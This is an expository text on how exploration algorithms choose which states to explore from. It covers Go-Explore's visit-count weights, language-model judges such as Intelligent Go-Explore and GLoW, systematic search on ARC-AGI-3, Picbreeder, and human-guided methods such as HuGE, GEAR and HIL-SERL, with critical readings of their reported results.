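### Choosing by visit count

Go-Explore's standard rule for choosing a cell uses only how often the search has been there. It selects each cell with a probability proportional to the weight

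$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt{C+1}}$$

where *C* is the number of rounds of exploration that have passed through the cell. Suppose the archive holds four cells:

| Visits | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 99 | 0.10 | 6% |

The rule favours new cells but never abandons old ones, so the search can still progress if the way forward starts from a familiar place. However, when there are many old cells, the search will usually select one of them instead of a new cell. If an archive holds 10,000 cells with 99 visits each and the search finds one new cell, the chance of selecting the new cell is about 0.07%, or once in 1,400 selections.

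On Atari this hardly matters. A round of 100 actions takes 400 frames, so a search of 2 billion frames includes about 5 million selections. But an agent limited to 20 selections would probably never return to the new cell.

For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues added terms that depend on the hand-chosen features. A cell's weight rises by 0.1 for each side, left or right, on which the archive has no neighbouring cell, and by 1 if no other cell at the same location has more keys. The program divides the total by 10 for each level the cell is behind the furthest level reached. On the furthest level, a cell with 99 visits, no neighbours and the most keys has a weight of 1.3 instead of 0.1, so the search chooses it 13 times as often. These changes greatly improved results. No similar rule helped much on Pitfall, perhaps because the game has nothing like a key to show which states have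 more potential.

The right preference also depends on the purpose of the search. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explores specialised desktop software to collect training examples for agents that use computers. Its formula gives a high score to screens that are few steps from the start and were reached by an action with a large visible effect. The score can also include how often actions succeed from that screen. The system saves the top fifth as snapshots of the whole virtual machine. Favouring shallow states makes sense when the aim is to cover many functions of a program, since an opening menu leads to more of them than a dialogue box does. On the combination lock, the same preference would keep sending the search back to the first few buttons.

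A model trained on the collected examples completed 64.1% of tasks on a test of scientific software, up from 5.9%. However, the system also used tutorials and typed commands, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of states alone.

### A language model as the judge

Visit counts say nothing about what a state contains. A person exploring a game would notice a locked door, remember it and come back with a key. Lu and colleagues tried to get this kind of judgement from a language model. Their system, Intelligent Go-Explore, keeps the archive and the resets but replaces the hand-written rules with three questions to GPT-4:

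1. Which state in this numbered list is the most promising?
2. Which action should the agent take next, given the actions it has already tried from this state?
3. Is this new state interesting enough to keep?

The third question replaces the cells. In games with many states, the program adds every new state to the archive and then asks the model which to remove.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of task. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers; for example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations and needed on average 70.8% less search than depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end before trying another. Other language-model agents stopped improving before solving every problem.

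In BabyAI, the agent sees part of a grid of rooms and follows an instruction, such as putting one object next to another. Intelligent Go-Explore followed this instruction successfully in 84% of runs with a budget of 250 steps. ReAct, which writes out its reasoning before each action but has no archive, did so in 48%. On easier instructions, such as picking up an object, the two did equally well.

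The largest difference was in Coin Collector, a text game set in a maze. Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin in 88% of runs, and the other agents never found it. The model tended to choose rooms with unexplored exits and drop rooms whose exits it had exhausted, a form of frontier exploration that nobody had programmed.

The researchers then replaced one component at a time. They swapped the model's choices of state or action for random ones, and the filter for an archive that kept everything. The last row of the table is a version of classic Go-Explore that selects by visit count. The figures are success rates.

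| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, "put next to" | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| No filtering of the archive | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| No record of actions already tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| All three choices without the model | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

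Choosing good actions mattered more than choosing good states in all three tasks. A language model can follow a recipe that calls for cooking the potato, while a random agent with a few hundred steps is unlikely to cook it at the right moment. In the Game of 24, which takes only three moves, keeping a record of the moves already tried helped the most.

The model's choice of state clearly helped in BabyAI. In the cooking game, the difference between 92% and 76% comes from 25 runs of each version and could be chance. The table also lacks a version in which the model chooses the actions but states are chosen by visit count. Random selection is a weak baseline, and classic Go-Explore does badly here at least partly because it acts at random. The experiment therefore shows that a model chooses states better than chance, but not that it chooses them better than Go-Explore's simple formula.

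Using a model only to choose where to search carries limited risk, because a bad choice wastes some steps but the task's own reward still determines success. Rewarding the agent for reaching states that the model scores highly is riskier.

### Value achieved and value still possible

Kim and Hwang (2025) argue in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* that "promising" is too vague a criterion. A state can be promising because it has already led to high scores, or because something valuable may lie beyond an obstacle that no attempt has passed. Their system, GLoW, asks the model to consider these two reasons separately.

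The idea comes from a standard formula for balancing exploration and exploitation, the upper confidence bound. It ranks each option by

$$\bar V(s)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where the first term is the average result so far and the second is a bonus that shrinks as the number of visits *nₛ* grows relative to the total *N*. GLoW replaces the bonus with the model's own estimate of what a state could lead to.

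The program keeps the five highest-scoring trajectories and asks the model to analyse them. In the text game Zork1, for example, the player may reach a cellar and die fighting a troll in several trajectories. The cellar has led to few points so far, but the repeated failures there suggest that there is more to find behind the troll. The model writes a summary of the milestones, obstacles, sources of points and places to investigate next, without assigning numerical values. It then uses the summary to pick a state from the archive.

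GLoW then explores three times from the chosen state. After each attempt, the model compares it with earlier attempts from the same state and with the five best trajectories, and notes which actions made a difference. The next attempt starts with these notes. In Zork1, for example, picking up a sword earns no points, but the model can learn from the comparison that attempts with the sword get past the troll.

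Kim and Hwang tested GLoW on ten text adventures from Jericho, a benchmark in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands. Zork1 recognises 697 words and commands of up to five words, which allows about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs at each step. Nearly all of these are nonsense, so the benchmark supplies a list of valid commands. The table compares GLoW with Intelligent Go-Explore, which also used GPT-4.1-mini and 1,000 steps, and with XTX, a trained agent based on Go-Explore that used 800,000 steps.

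| Game | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW | XTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 |
| Zork3 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Enchanter | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| Deephome | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Ludicorp | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Balances | 10.0 | 16.7 | 24 |
| Ztuu | 15.0 | 29.3 | no result |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.6 |
| Detective | 316.7 | 310.0 | 312.2 |
| Temple | 13.7 | 13.0 | no result |

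GLoW came close to XTX on several games with a small fraction of the steps, and each run cost $4 to $6. It needed fewer steps partly because of pretraining, whereas XTX has to learn the basics of each game by trial and error. Kim and Hwang checked whether the model had memorised the games by asking it for directions between locations. It answered 10.9% of the questions correctly for Zork1 and 19.7% for Ludicorp, which suggests that it had memorised little of their maps.

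GLoW did no better than Intelligent Go-Explore on Pentari, Detective and Temple. Much higher scores were possible on Pentari, where a tree-search method scored 70 with about 400,000 steps. But none of the language-model agents averaged more than 30 there, so choosing better among archived states may not help when no attempt gets past a particular puzzle.

Each score is an average of only three runs, and some runs differed widely. On Enchanter, GLoW led Intelligent Go-Explore by 11.7 points, with a reported spread of 20.1. The leads on Zork1 and Ludicorp are much larger than the spreads. The researchers chose three attempts per state after testing values from one to five on six of the same games, which may inflate the results slightly.

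Making more attempts from each state gives GLoW more to compare but fewer chances to choose a state. A budget of 1,000 steps allows 20 attempts of 50 steps each. With one attempt per state, GLoW scored 59.0 on Zork1 and 34.0 on Ludicorp, because it had nothing to compare. With five, it scored 59.3 and 53.3, because it might choose a state only three times in the run.

Kim and Hwang also removed parts of the system:

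| Version | Zork1 | Enchanter | Deephome | Ludicorp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GLoW | 73.0 | 61.7 | 75.0 | 73.7 |
| No comparison between attempts | 70.0 | 51.7 | 56.7 | 54.7 |
| No analysis of values | 62.0 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| No stored best trajectories | 61.7 | 53.3 | 57.7 | 63.3 |
| None of these | 51.3 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 22.0 |

The second-to-last change removes the trajectories from both the choice of state and the choice of actions. Removing the analysis of values is the most direct test of the central idea, which is to separate achieved from possible value. That version scored about 10 to 14 points lower on three of these games and less than 2 points lower on Enchanter, but its spreads on the three games were 15 to 26 points. The evidence that the whole system helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that this separation helps. On Ludicorp, removing any one part lowered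 the score by at most 19 points and removing all of them lowered it by 52, so the parts may partly substitute for one another.

### Frontier search on ARC-AGI-3

In a small enough game, an agent can explore from every state it finds without deciding which ones are promising. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of short puzzle games without instructions, shows the extent to which this works. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. It has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and its only reward is for reaching the next level.

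Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built a program that learns nothing and searches systematically. It draws a map of the states it has reached and the actions that connect them, then repeats these steps:

1. If the current state has an untested action of sufficient priority, try one at random.
2. Otherwise, take the shortest known route to a state that has one.
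3. If no such state is within reach, accept actions of lower priority.

Even this program needs a rule for grouping states. A status bar that counts down the remaining steps can make each return to a position look like a new state, so the program hides anything that resembles one. It also groups actions, because some games let the agent click on any of 4,096 squares. It divides the picture into patches of a single colour, treats each patch as one button and tries the most likely buttons first.

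On six preview games with 52 levels in total, the program solved 19 levels with 4,000 actions per game, while random play solved 9. In eight-hour runs, it solved a median of 30. On the three games used for the official ranking, an agent based on GPT-4.1 solved 5 levels, while random play solved 6 and the systematic search solved 10 with the same number of actions as the agent. The map was important on one game, where the full program solved 7 levels and a version that preferred untested actions but couldn't navigate back to distant ones solved 4.

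The search failed on levels with very many states. It also assumes that the same action always has the same effect and that the screen shows everything relevant, but at least one later level hides part of the board.

The benchmark's full version, launched in March 2026, also measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people need when they first see it (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The best verified score from a leading model was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning, the model scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person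 on 96% of levels. In December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the same kind of set-up.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 30 of 52 levels, because the games and the scoring differ. But the systematic search would probably score poorly on the new measure even on levels it finishes. Suppose a level has 1,000 reachable states and four possible actions. The search may have to test all 4,000 state-action combinations, because it doesn't use what it learns in one state to predict what will happen in another. A player who has worked out that the arrow keys move a block can predict most of those results without testing them.

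The leading models explore in this second way. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs without internet access and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agent tests ideas about the rules with short batches of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files.

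An agent of this kind still depends on its memory, although it stores rules, whereas an archive stores states. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the official set-up.

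Systematic search remains useful once the agent knows the rules. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and plan inside it. The agent can try thousands of actions in the program without using any moves in the real game. The method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, with a second run for games that went badly.

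## Using human judgment to steer exploration

A person can decide which states deserve more effort, as can a formula or a language model. The reason to ask a person is that people can often recognise a promising state that they could not have specified in advance. Woolley and Stanley give the example of a robot learning to walk. Someone watching can see that certain leg swings are promising even if the robot falls, but would find it very hard to write a reward that picks them out.

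A person can help in four main ways. With the maze robot, they could choose one robot from a screen of candidates as the parent of the next generation, or judge which of two positions in the maze is closer to the exit. They could also watch two recorded runs and say which is better, or take the controls when the robot heads for a dead end and let go once it is back on course. Choosing a parent or comparing positions mainly affects where the search goes next. Comparisons of whole runs usually become a reward, and taking the controls adds good actions directly to the robot's experience.

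### Breeding pictures on Picbreeder

The best-known case of people choosing which results a search builds on is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from about 2008 to 2016. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced 15 new images by mutating and combining the small neural networks that drew the chosen ones. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs a colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. Visitors could publish images for others to breed from later, which made the gallery a shared archive.

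The Picbreeder site as a whole had no target. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes how Kenneth Stanley, who created the site with his students, was breeding an alien in 2007 when it turned into a race car. Visitors who wanted a particular picture, such as a butterfly, tended to find the site frustrating. Novices with no expectations often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

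One line of descent produced an image of a skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the visitors who selected them weren't trying to make a skull.

### Trying to evolve the skull again

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same algorithm could rediscover six Picbreeder images when each was set as the target. They replaced visitors' choices with a score for resemblance to the target, based on the brightness of each pixel and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and ran the search 20 times for each image, with up to 30,000 generations per run.

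| Image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Average generations when successful | Connections on Picbreeder | Connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | none | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | none | 75 | none |
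| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | none | 57 | none |

The score worked when the algorithm was given the right network structure for the simple pattern and only had to tune five connection weights. The algorithm then succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. Woolley and Stanley blame the failures on deception. A doughnut can be a stepping stone to a skull, but the algorithm discards it because the two don't look alike. They add that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the problem worse, because it would penalise such stepping stones more heavily.

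The raw numbers overstate the advantage of Picbreeder's visitors over automated search. The skull's lineage involved at most 1,110 images, while the 20 automated runs went through about 90 million without reproducing it. But the researchers picked the skull afterwards, from thousands of published pictures, because it was striking. Nobody had set out to evolve a skull on Picbreeder, so the fair measure of the site is how often it produces something interesting. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch.

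Algorithms can escape this kind of deception without a person's help. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) revisited the task of recreating images that users had evolved. They found that quality diversity algorithms, which keep the best candidate of each kind, matched the images far better than a search that selected only for resemblance to the target.

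### Fitting the skull by gradient descent

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, showed that gradient descent can produce a copy of the skull that looks identical to the original. They rebuilt the evolved network as a conventional layered network that performs the same computation, replaced its weights with random values and trained it for 100,000 steps on the colour of every pixel. When they trained the evolved network's original, sparser structure in the same way, all three runs got stuck.

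Gradient descent can therefore reach the skull when it is the target. This does not show that an evolutionary algorithm could do so by selecting for resemblance, because gradient descent works with much more information. The evolutionary algorithm got one score per picture, while gradient descent used the error at each of 65,536 pixels to calculate how every weight should change. A reinforcement learner with a sparse reward is much closer to the evolutionary algorithm's situation, since nobody tells it the correct action at each step.

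Gradient descent also needed the finished picture to copy, which existed only because Picbreeder's visitors had already found the skull. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people can recognise something valuable that nobody had specified, but it rules out the broader claim that pursuing an objective makes the skull unreachable.

Kumar and colleagues focused mainly on the internal workings of the two networks. The evolved network uses the same components to draw both sides of the skull, and changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight usually distorts the picture. They suggest that the order in which features are discovered matters, because symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. They suspect that large models are similarly disorganised inside, which could limit how well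 they generalise. However, the detailed comparison covers only three pictures and relies mostly on visual inspection.

Later work suggests that networks can become orderly without people guiding the search. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the main network's internal activity, and rewarded the main network when that activity was easy to compress. Gradient descent then produced more regular internal patterns for a Picbreeder butterfly. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions when the network's depth and number of connections fall within a narrow range.

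### Replacing the visitors with a model

If people contribute a general sense of what looks interesting, a model trained on human images and text might supply it too. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and let a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose the images. Each archive came from 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. In some experiments, the model had a different personality in each session, such as one that looks for the dry red of terracotta clay.

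Object recall measured how closely an archive came to depicting 1,824 common objects, visual coverage measured how widely its images varied, and semantic coverage measured how widely descriptions of those images varied. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Who chose the images | Object recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
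| Model with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With enough personalities, the model matched people on object recall and semantic coverage but not on visual coverage. The match is probably less close than it looks, because noisy patterns that resemble nothing made up 10% to 20% of the archives with many personalities and may have inflated the coverage scores. Without added variety, the model tended to publish dozens of near-copies of the same picture and keep breeding from the same few ancestors.

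Earle and colleagues still found the human archive more evocative and diverse. They also compared how people and the model arrived at pictures of a car. People went from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. The model took smaller steps, from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then the car. This is a single pair of examples, but it fits the idea that people are more willing to abandon what they were making when something better turns up.

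### Choosing robots in the maze

It is hard to judge how much human choices help in Picbreeder because, unlike the deceptive maze, it has no agreed measure of success. In their later study, Woolley and Stanley combined human choices with novelty search, so that the program did most of the exploring and people tired less quickly.

The screen showed 12 candidate robots, each as a trail through the maze. The user selected one or more and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred a new set of 12 directly from the selection. "Novelty" started a novelty search from the selected robots and stopped when it had found at least 12 that behaved differently from anything seen so far. "Optimize" ran an ordinary search that rewarded closeness to the exit, which is useful once no wall stands between the robot and the exit.

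Six users who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times, for 30 runs per maze. The table shows the average number of robots each method had to evaluate. The third method rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
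| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for closeness to the exit | 55,066 | solved in 4 of 30 runs |

Users made about 30 choices per run on the medium maze and 32 on the hard one, roughly one for every 230 robots. On the hard maze, they pressed "Novelty" 59% of the time. Runs there took under seven minutes on average, including the user's thinking time, while novelty search alone took 3.5 times as long. The resulting networks were simpler, averaging 0.5 hidden nodes compared with 3.3 for novelty search.

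Woolley and Stanley included the waypoint reward to address the objection that the users could see the maze and the robots could not. This reward encodes the correct route and removes the attraction of dead ends, yet searching with it took 3.6 times as many evaluations as the users needed on the hard maze. They argue that the route through the maze differs from the route through the space of possible networks. A robot may get further along the corridor than others and still be a poor parent, for example because it got there by looping back on itself. A user can spot and avoid such a robot, but the waypoint reward favours it.

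The control shows that a simple reward based on the route can't replace the users. But the researchers never hid the maze from the users, who might have done worse without seeing the route. They probably drew on both the map and their sense of which movements looked promising, and in an unfamiliar task they might have neither. Users could also restart a run that seemed stuck, which may explain part of their lead even though the count includes the evaluations from before each restart.

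### Asking which state is closer

Choosing parents requires a person to be present at every step. Torne and colleagues designed Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) to work with occasional answers from people who know nothing about robotics. An annotator sees a picture of the goal and pictures of two states the robot has reached, then clicks on the state that looks closer to the goal. The annotator can also answer "I don't know".

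A neural network learns from these answers to assign each state *s* an estimated distance *d*(*s*, *g*) from the goal *g*. A larger number means further away. The network assumes that the probability of an annotator judging *s*₁ closer than *s*₂ is

$$P(s_1\text{ closer})=\frac{e^{-d(s_1,g)}}{e^{-d(s_1,g)}+e^{-d(s_2,g)}}$$

Two states at distances 1 and 3 would get a probability of 88% for the first, and two at equal distances would get 50%. Training adjusts the network to make the answers it has received as probable as possible. Only differences between distances matter, so the numbers have no unit. (The paper's own equation for this step has the opposite sign, but its text and its rule for selecting states treat *d* as a distance.)

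As in Go-Explore, the robot goes back to a state it has already reached and explores from there. HuGE selects that state with probability

$$p(s)=\frac{e^{-\alpha d(s,g)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{-\alpha d(s',g)}}$$

where the sum covers the states reached so far and α sets how far the search trusts the estimates. The table gives the chances of selecting each of three states.

| Estimated distance | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
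|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 71% | 95% |
| 2 | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| 4 | 33% | 4% | 0.01% |

The whole method repeats these steps:

1. Select a state with the formula above.
2. Use a goal-conditioned policy to go there, then take random actions.
3. Store the trajectory and train the policy on it.
4. From time to time, collect more comparisons and update the distance estimates.

The third step uses hindsight relabelling rather than the human answers, so the policy learns to reach every state the robot has visited, whether or not an annotator thought that state was close to the goal.

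### Why the labels stay out of the reward

Many systems turn human comparisons into a reward and train the policy to maximise it. The policy can then learn the annotators' mistakes. Suppose annotators judge positions in the maze by straight-line distance to the goal, estimating 1 for a dead end and 3 for a spot on the correct route. A policy rewarded for low estimated distance would learn to enter the dead end and stay there, just as it would with the original deceptive reward.

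With only these two states and α at 1, HuGE would explore from the dead end 88% of the time and from the correct route 12% of the time. The search would be slower but could still succeed. With α at 3, the correct route's share would drop to 0.25%, so protection against wrong feedback depends on not trusting the annotators too much. Torne and colleagues say that the policy still converges to the best solution when feedback is wrong or missing. This can be true only if the search keeps returning to the states that matter and random actions from those states sometimes lead further.

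Experiments in six simulated tasks, including block stacking, a kitchen and two mazes, compared using feedback to choose which states to explore from with turning it into a reward. A hand-written distance formula supplied the feedback instead of people. Choosing states worked better, and eventually did as well as an oracle that always chose the best state to explore from. PPO performed very poorly in most of the tasks when it used the same formula directly as a reward, so the formula was too crude to serve as a reward but good enough to choose where to explore.

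Because HuGE learns to estimate distance, it also needed about half as many labels as an earlier method in which people picked the states to explore from. Each choice in that method applied only to the state picked, whereas HuGE's network can apply the same judgment to similar states that nobody has labelled. Adding errors to the answers slowed learning but did not prevent it.

How often to ask people for labels depends on whether labels or practice is harder to get. In a maze of four rooms, asking more often reduced the amount of practice the robot needed but increased the total number of labels. Practice is easy to get in a simulator, so it makes sense to save labels there by asking less often. On a real robot, where practice is harder to get, it may be better to ask more often.

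### Labels from 109 people

Torne and colleagues then tested HuGE with real annotators on the kitchen task, in which a simulated robot must open a sliding door, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The 109 volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, lived in 13 countries and answered whenever they liked. The researchers suggested that each volunteer give 30 labels, which took less than two minutes. Together the volunteers gave 2,678 labels, so the whole experiment took about three hours of human time.

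The robot learned the task and did better with these labels than with answers from the formula. It also did better than in a repeat with 1,670 labels from four people. This is some evidence that using a larger, more varied group doesn't hurt performance, but it is hard to conclude more because the number of labels also differed.

Two trials used a real robot arm, with one annotator each. In the first, the robot learned to pick up socks and put them in the right place, using about 130 labels over 20 or 30 hours (the paper gives both figures). In the second, it learned to draw the letter U, using 150 labels over six hours. The drawing task had no reward, so two people scored the results from 0 to 10.

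Both robots started with a policy trained on five imperfect demonstrations. Demonstrations also provide comparisons with little extra effort, because later states are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones. A demonstration with 100 states yields 4,950 pairs. The robots improved during training, but these trials don't separate the effect of the annotators' labels from that of the demonstrations and practice.

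### Training without resets

The trials also had to be reset after each attempt. A mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners, and the arm wiped its drawing board. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, removed the need for a separate reset with a successor called GEAR. The robot alternates between heading for the goal and returning to its starting position, so it resets itself while it practises.

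Without resets, the robot may not be able to get from its current state to one that looks close to the goal. HuGE doesn't check for this, so it can send the robot after unreachable states until it gets trapped. GEAR uses a separate model to estimate how often the robot's experience contains a trip from its current state to the proposed one, and rejects the proposed state if the estimate is too low. It then chooses among the remaining states by estimated distance to the goal, as HuGE does. If none remain, the robot acts at random.

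In four simulated tasks without resets, GEAR learned successfully and did better than HuGE and several other methods. As before, a program supplied the labels. Paid workers recruited online labeled for a real wheeled robot, which learned to find its way across a living room with 453 labels from 40 people over eight hours. A real robot arm learned to push a bowl with 200 labels from 22 people in one hour. Each robot began with about ten demonstrations given by a person using remote control.

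A comparison provides at most one bit of information, so 453 labels contain less than 60 bytes. That was enough because the labels only had to point the search in roughly the right direction, while the robot learned how to move from its own experience. Balsells and colleagues list the lack of safety guarantees among the system's limits. They also warn that past trips are a valid guide to what the robot can reach only in the small class of physical systems that move slowly enough for momentum to matter little.

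### Comparing whole trajectories

A comparison of two states makes sense only if the goal is itself a state. No single screen shows what it means to play a game well or to do a backflip gracefully. For such tasks, people can compare short recordings of behaviour. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a network could learn a reward from these comparisons. It predicts a reward for each step, and the predicted totals *R*₁ and *R*₂ for two clips determine how likely a person is to prefer the first:

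$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted reward. Language-model developers later used the same approach to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer.

Learning a reward from human comparisons can remove the need to write one, but it doesn't by itself solve exploration, because people can only compare what the agent does. Random play in Montezuma's Revenge earns a reward so rarely that a person would have to watch around 20,000 clips of 25 steps each to see the agent pick up the first key. The person could instead prefer clips in which the agent gets further down the ladder. The learned reward would then act as shaping, and carry the same risk of leading the agent to a place it can't continue from.

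In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) combined expert demonstrations with human comparisons of the agent's behavior. The agent first learned to imitate an expert, which took it to parts of the game it would rarely have found alone. The researchers then trained a reward model on the comparisons and demonstrations so that the agent could improve on what it had copied. This let it learn exploration-heavy games such as Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge without access to the score. The method beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and exceeded human performance in two.

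Most of the exploration in these experiments came from the demonstrations, much as it does when an agent trains backward from a recorded game. The comparisons helped the agent choose which of the behaviours it could already produce to keep. To speed up their experiments, the researchers generated many of the comparisons automatically from the game score, which gives more consistent answers than a person would.

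### Taking the controls during an attempt

A demonstration shows what to do in the states an expert visits, but a learner makes mistakes and ends up in other states. An operator watching the learner can take over, correct the mistake and let it continue. On the 20-step combination lock, an agent that presses the right button 90% of the time opens the lock on only 12% of its attempts. If a person corrected each wrong press before it took effect, they would step in twice per attempt on average, and every attempt would end with a reward.

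Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used this approach in HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The robot earns a reward only when a classifier labels its camera images as showing a completed task. An operator can take control at any time to correct the robot. The system stores these corrections with the initial demonstrations and uses reinforcement learning to learn from both, as well as from the robot's own attempts. The operator steps in often at first and less as the robot improves.

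After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as assembling computer parts and fitting a timing belt. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots that had learned only by imitation and completed the tasks 1.8 times as fast. The gain in speed shows that the robots learned something through reinforcement learning that the operators had not demonstrated.

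Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied a related method called RECAP to a large pretrained robot model later in 2025. RECAP combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by remote operators, and it treats every correction as a good action. The robots learned to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Because the pretrained model could already do parts of these tasks, the result is stronger evidence about making a robot reliable than about finding a first success.

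Corrections contain much more information than comparisons because they show the robot what to do, but they also require more of people. HIL-SERL needs a skilled operator to watch the robot throughout its training. By contrast, the 453 comparison labels for GEAR's wheeled robot came from 40 people over eight hours. At the pace of the kitchen volunteers, the labeling itself would have taken about half an hour in total.

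## Limits of human guidance

Human guidance worked well in the maze, the kitchen and the living room partly because those searches were small and the people helping knew roughly what a solution would look like. In a larger or less familiar search, people get tired and overlook states that matter. Their mistakes also do more damage when an agent trains to maximise their approval than when it uses their answers only to decide where to explore.

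### Fatigue

Woolley and Stanley cite a finding by Takagi that a session of interactive evolution typically lasts only 10 to 20 generations, because users get tired. At that rate, Picbreeder's skull image, which took 74 generations, would have needed at least four sessions. Picbreeder's visitors avoided this limit by building on each other's pictures, but an automated search can produce more than any group of visitors could inspect. With hand-chosen features, Go-Explore's archive for Pitfall holds up to 51,000 cells. Ibarz and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, assume that a person can make 750 comparisons an hour. Sorting 51,000 cells from least to most promising would take about 700,000 comparisons, or over 900 hours.

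The usual remedy is to train a model on people's answers and use it to evaluate the remaining states. Torne and colleagues compared their version of this, HuGE, with an earlier method in which the robot explored only from states that a person had picked. A program simulated the person. When it answered once every 100 episodes, two of the earlier method's four runs failed, and when it answered once every 500, three failed. HuGE's learned distance estimates kept working at both intervals. Five comparisons per round of questions worked about as well as 20 or 100, though a single comparison was much worse.

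In another test, the researchers stopped updating the estimates before the robot had discovered all four rooms of its maze. The robot still reached the goal, but the earlier they stopped, the longer it took. The estimates generalized to unseen rooms in this maze, where two coordinates describe every state. There is less reason to expect this in a game whose next level introduces new objects and rules, so people would have to answer more questions. Even the 6,800 comparisons in the longest experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, which took about nine hours of work, covered less than 1% of what the agent did during training.

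### Stepping stones that look worthless

A person asked which of two states is closer to the goal may choose a dead end beside the exit, and that feedback can mislead an agent in the same way as a deceptive reward. Balsells and colleagues acknowledge that closeness is hard to estimate before someone has solved the task.

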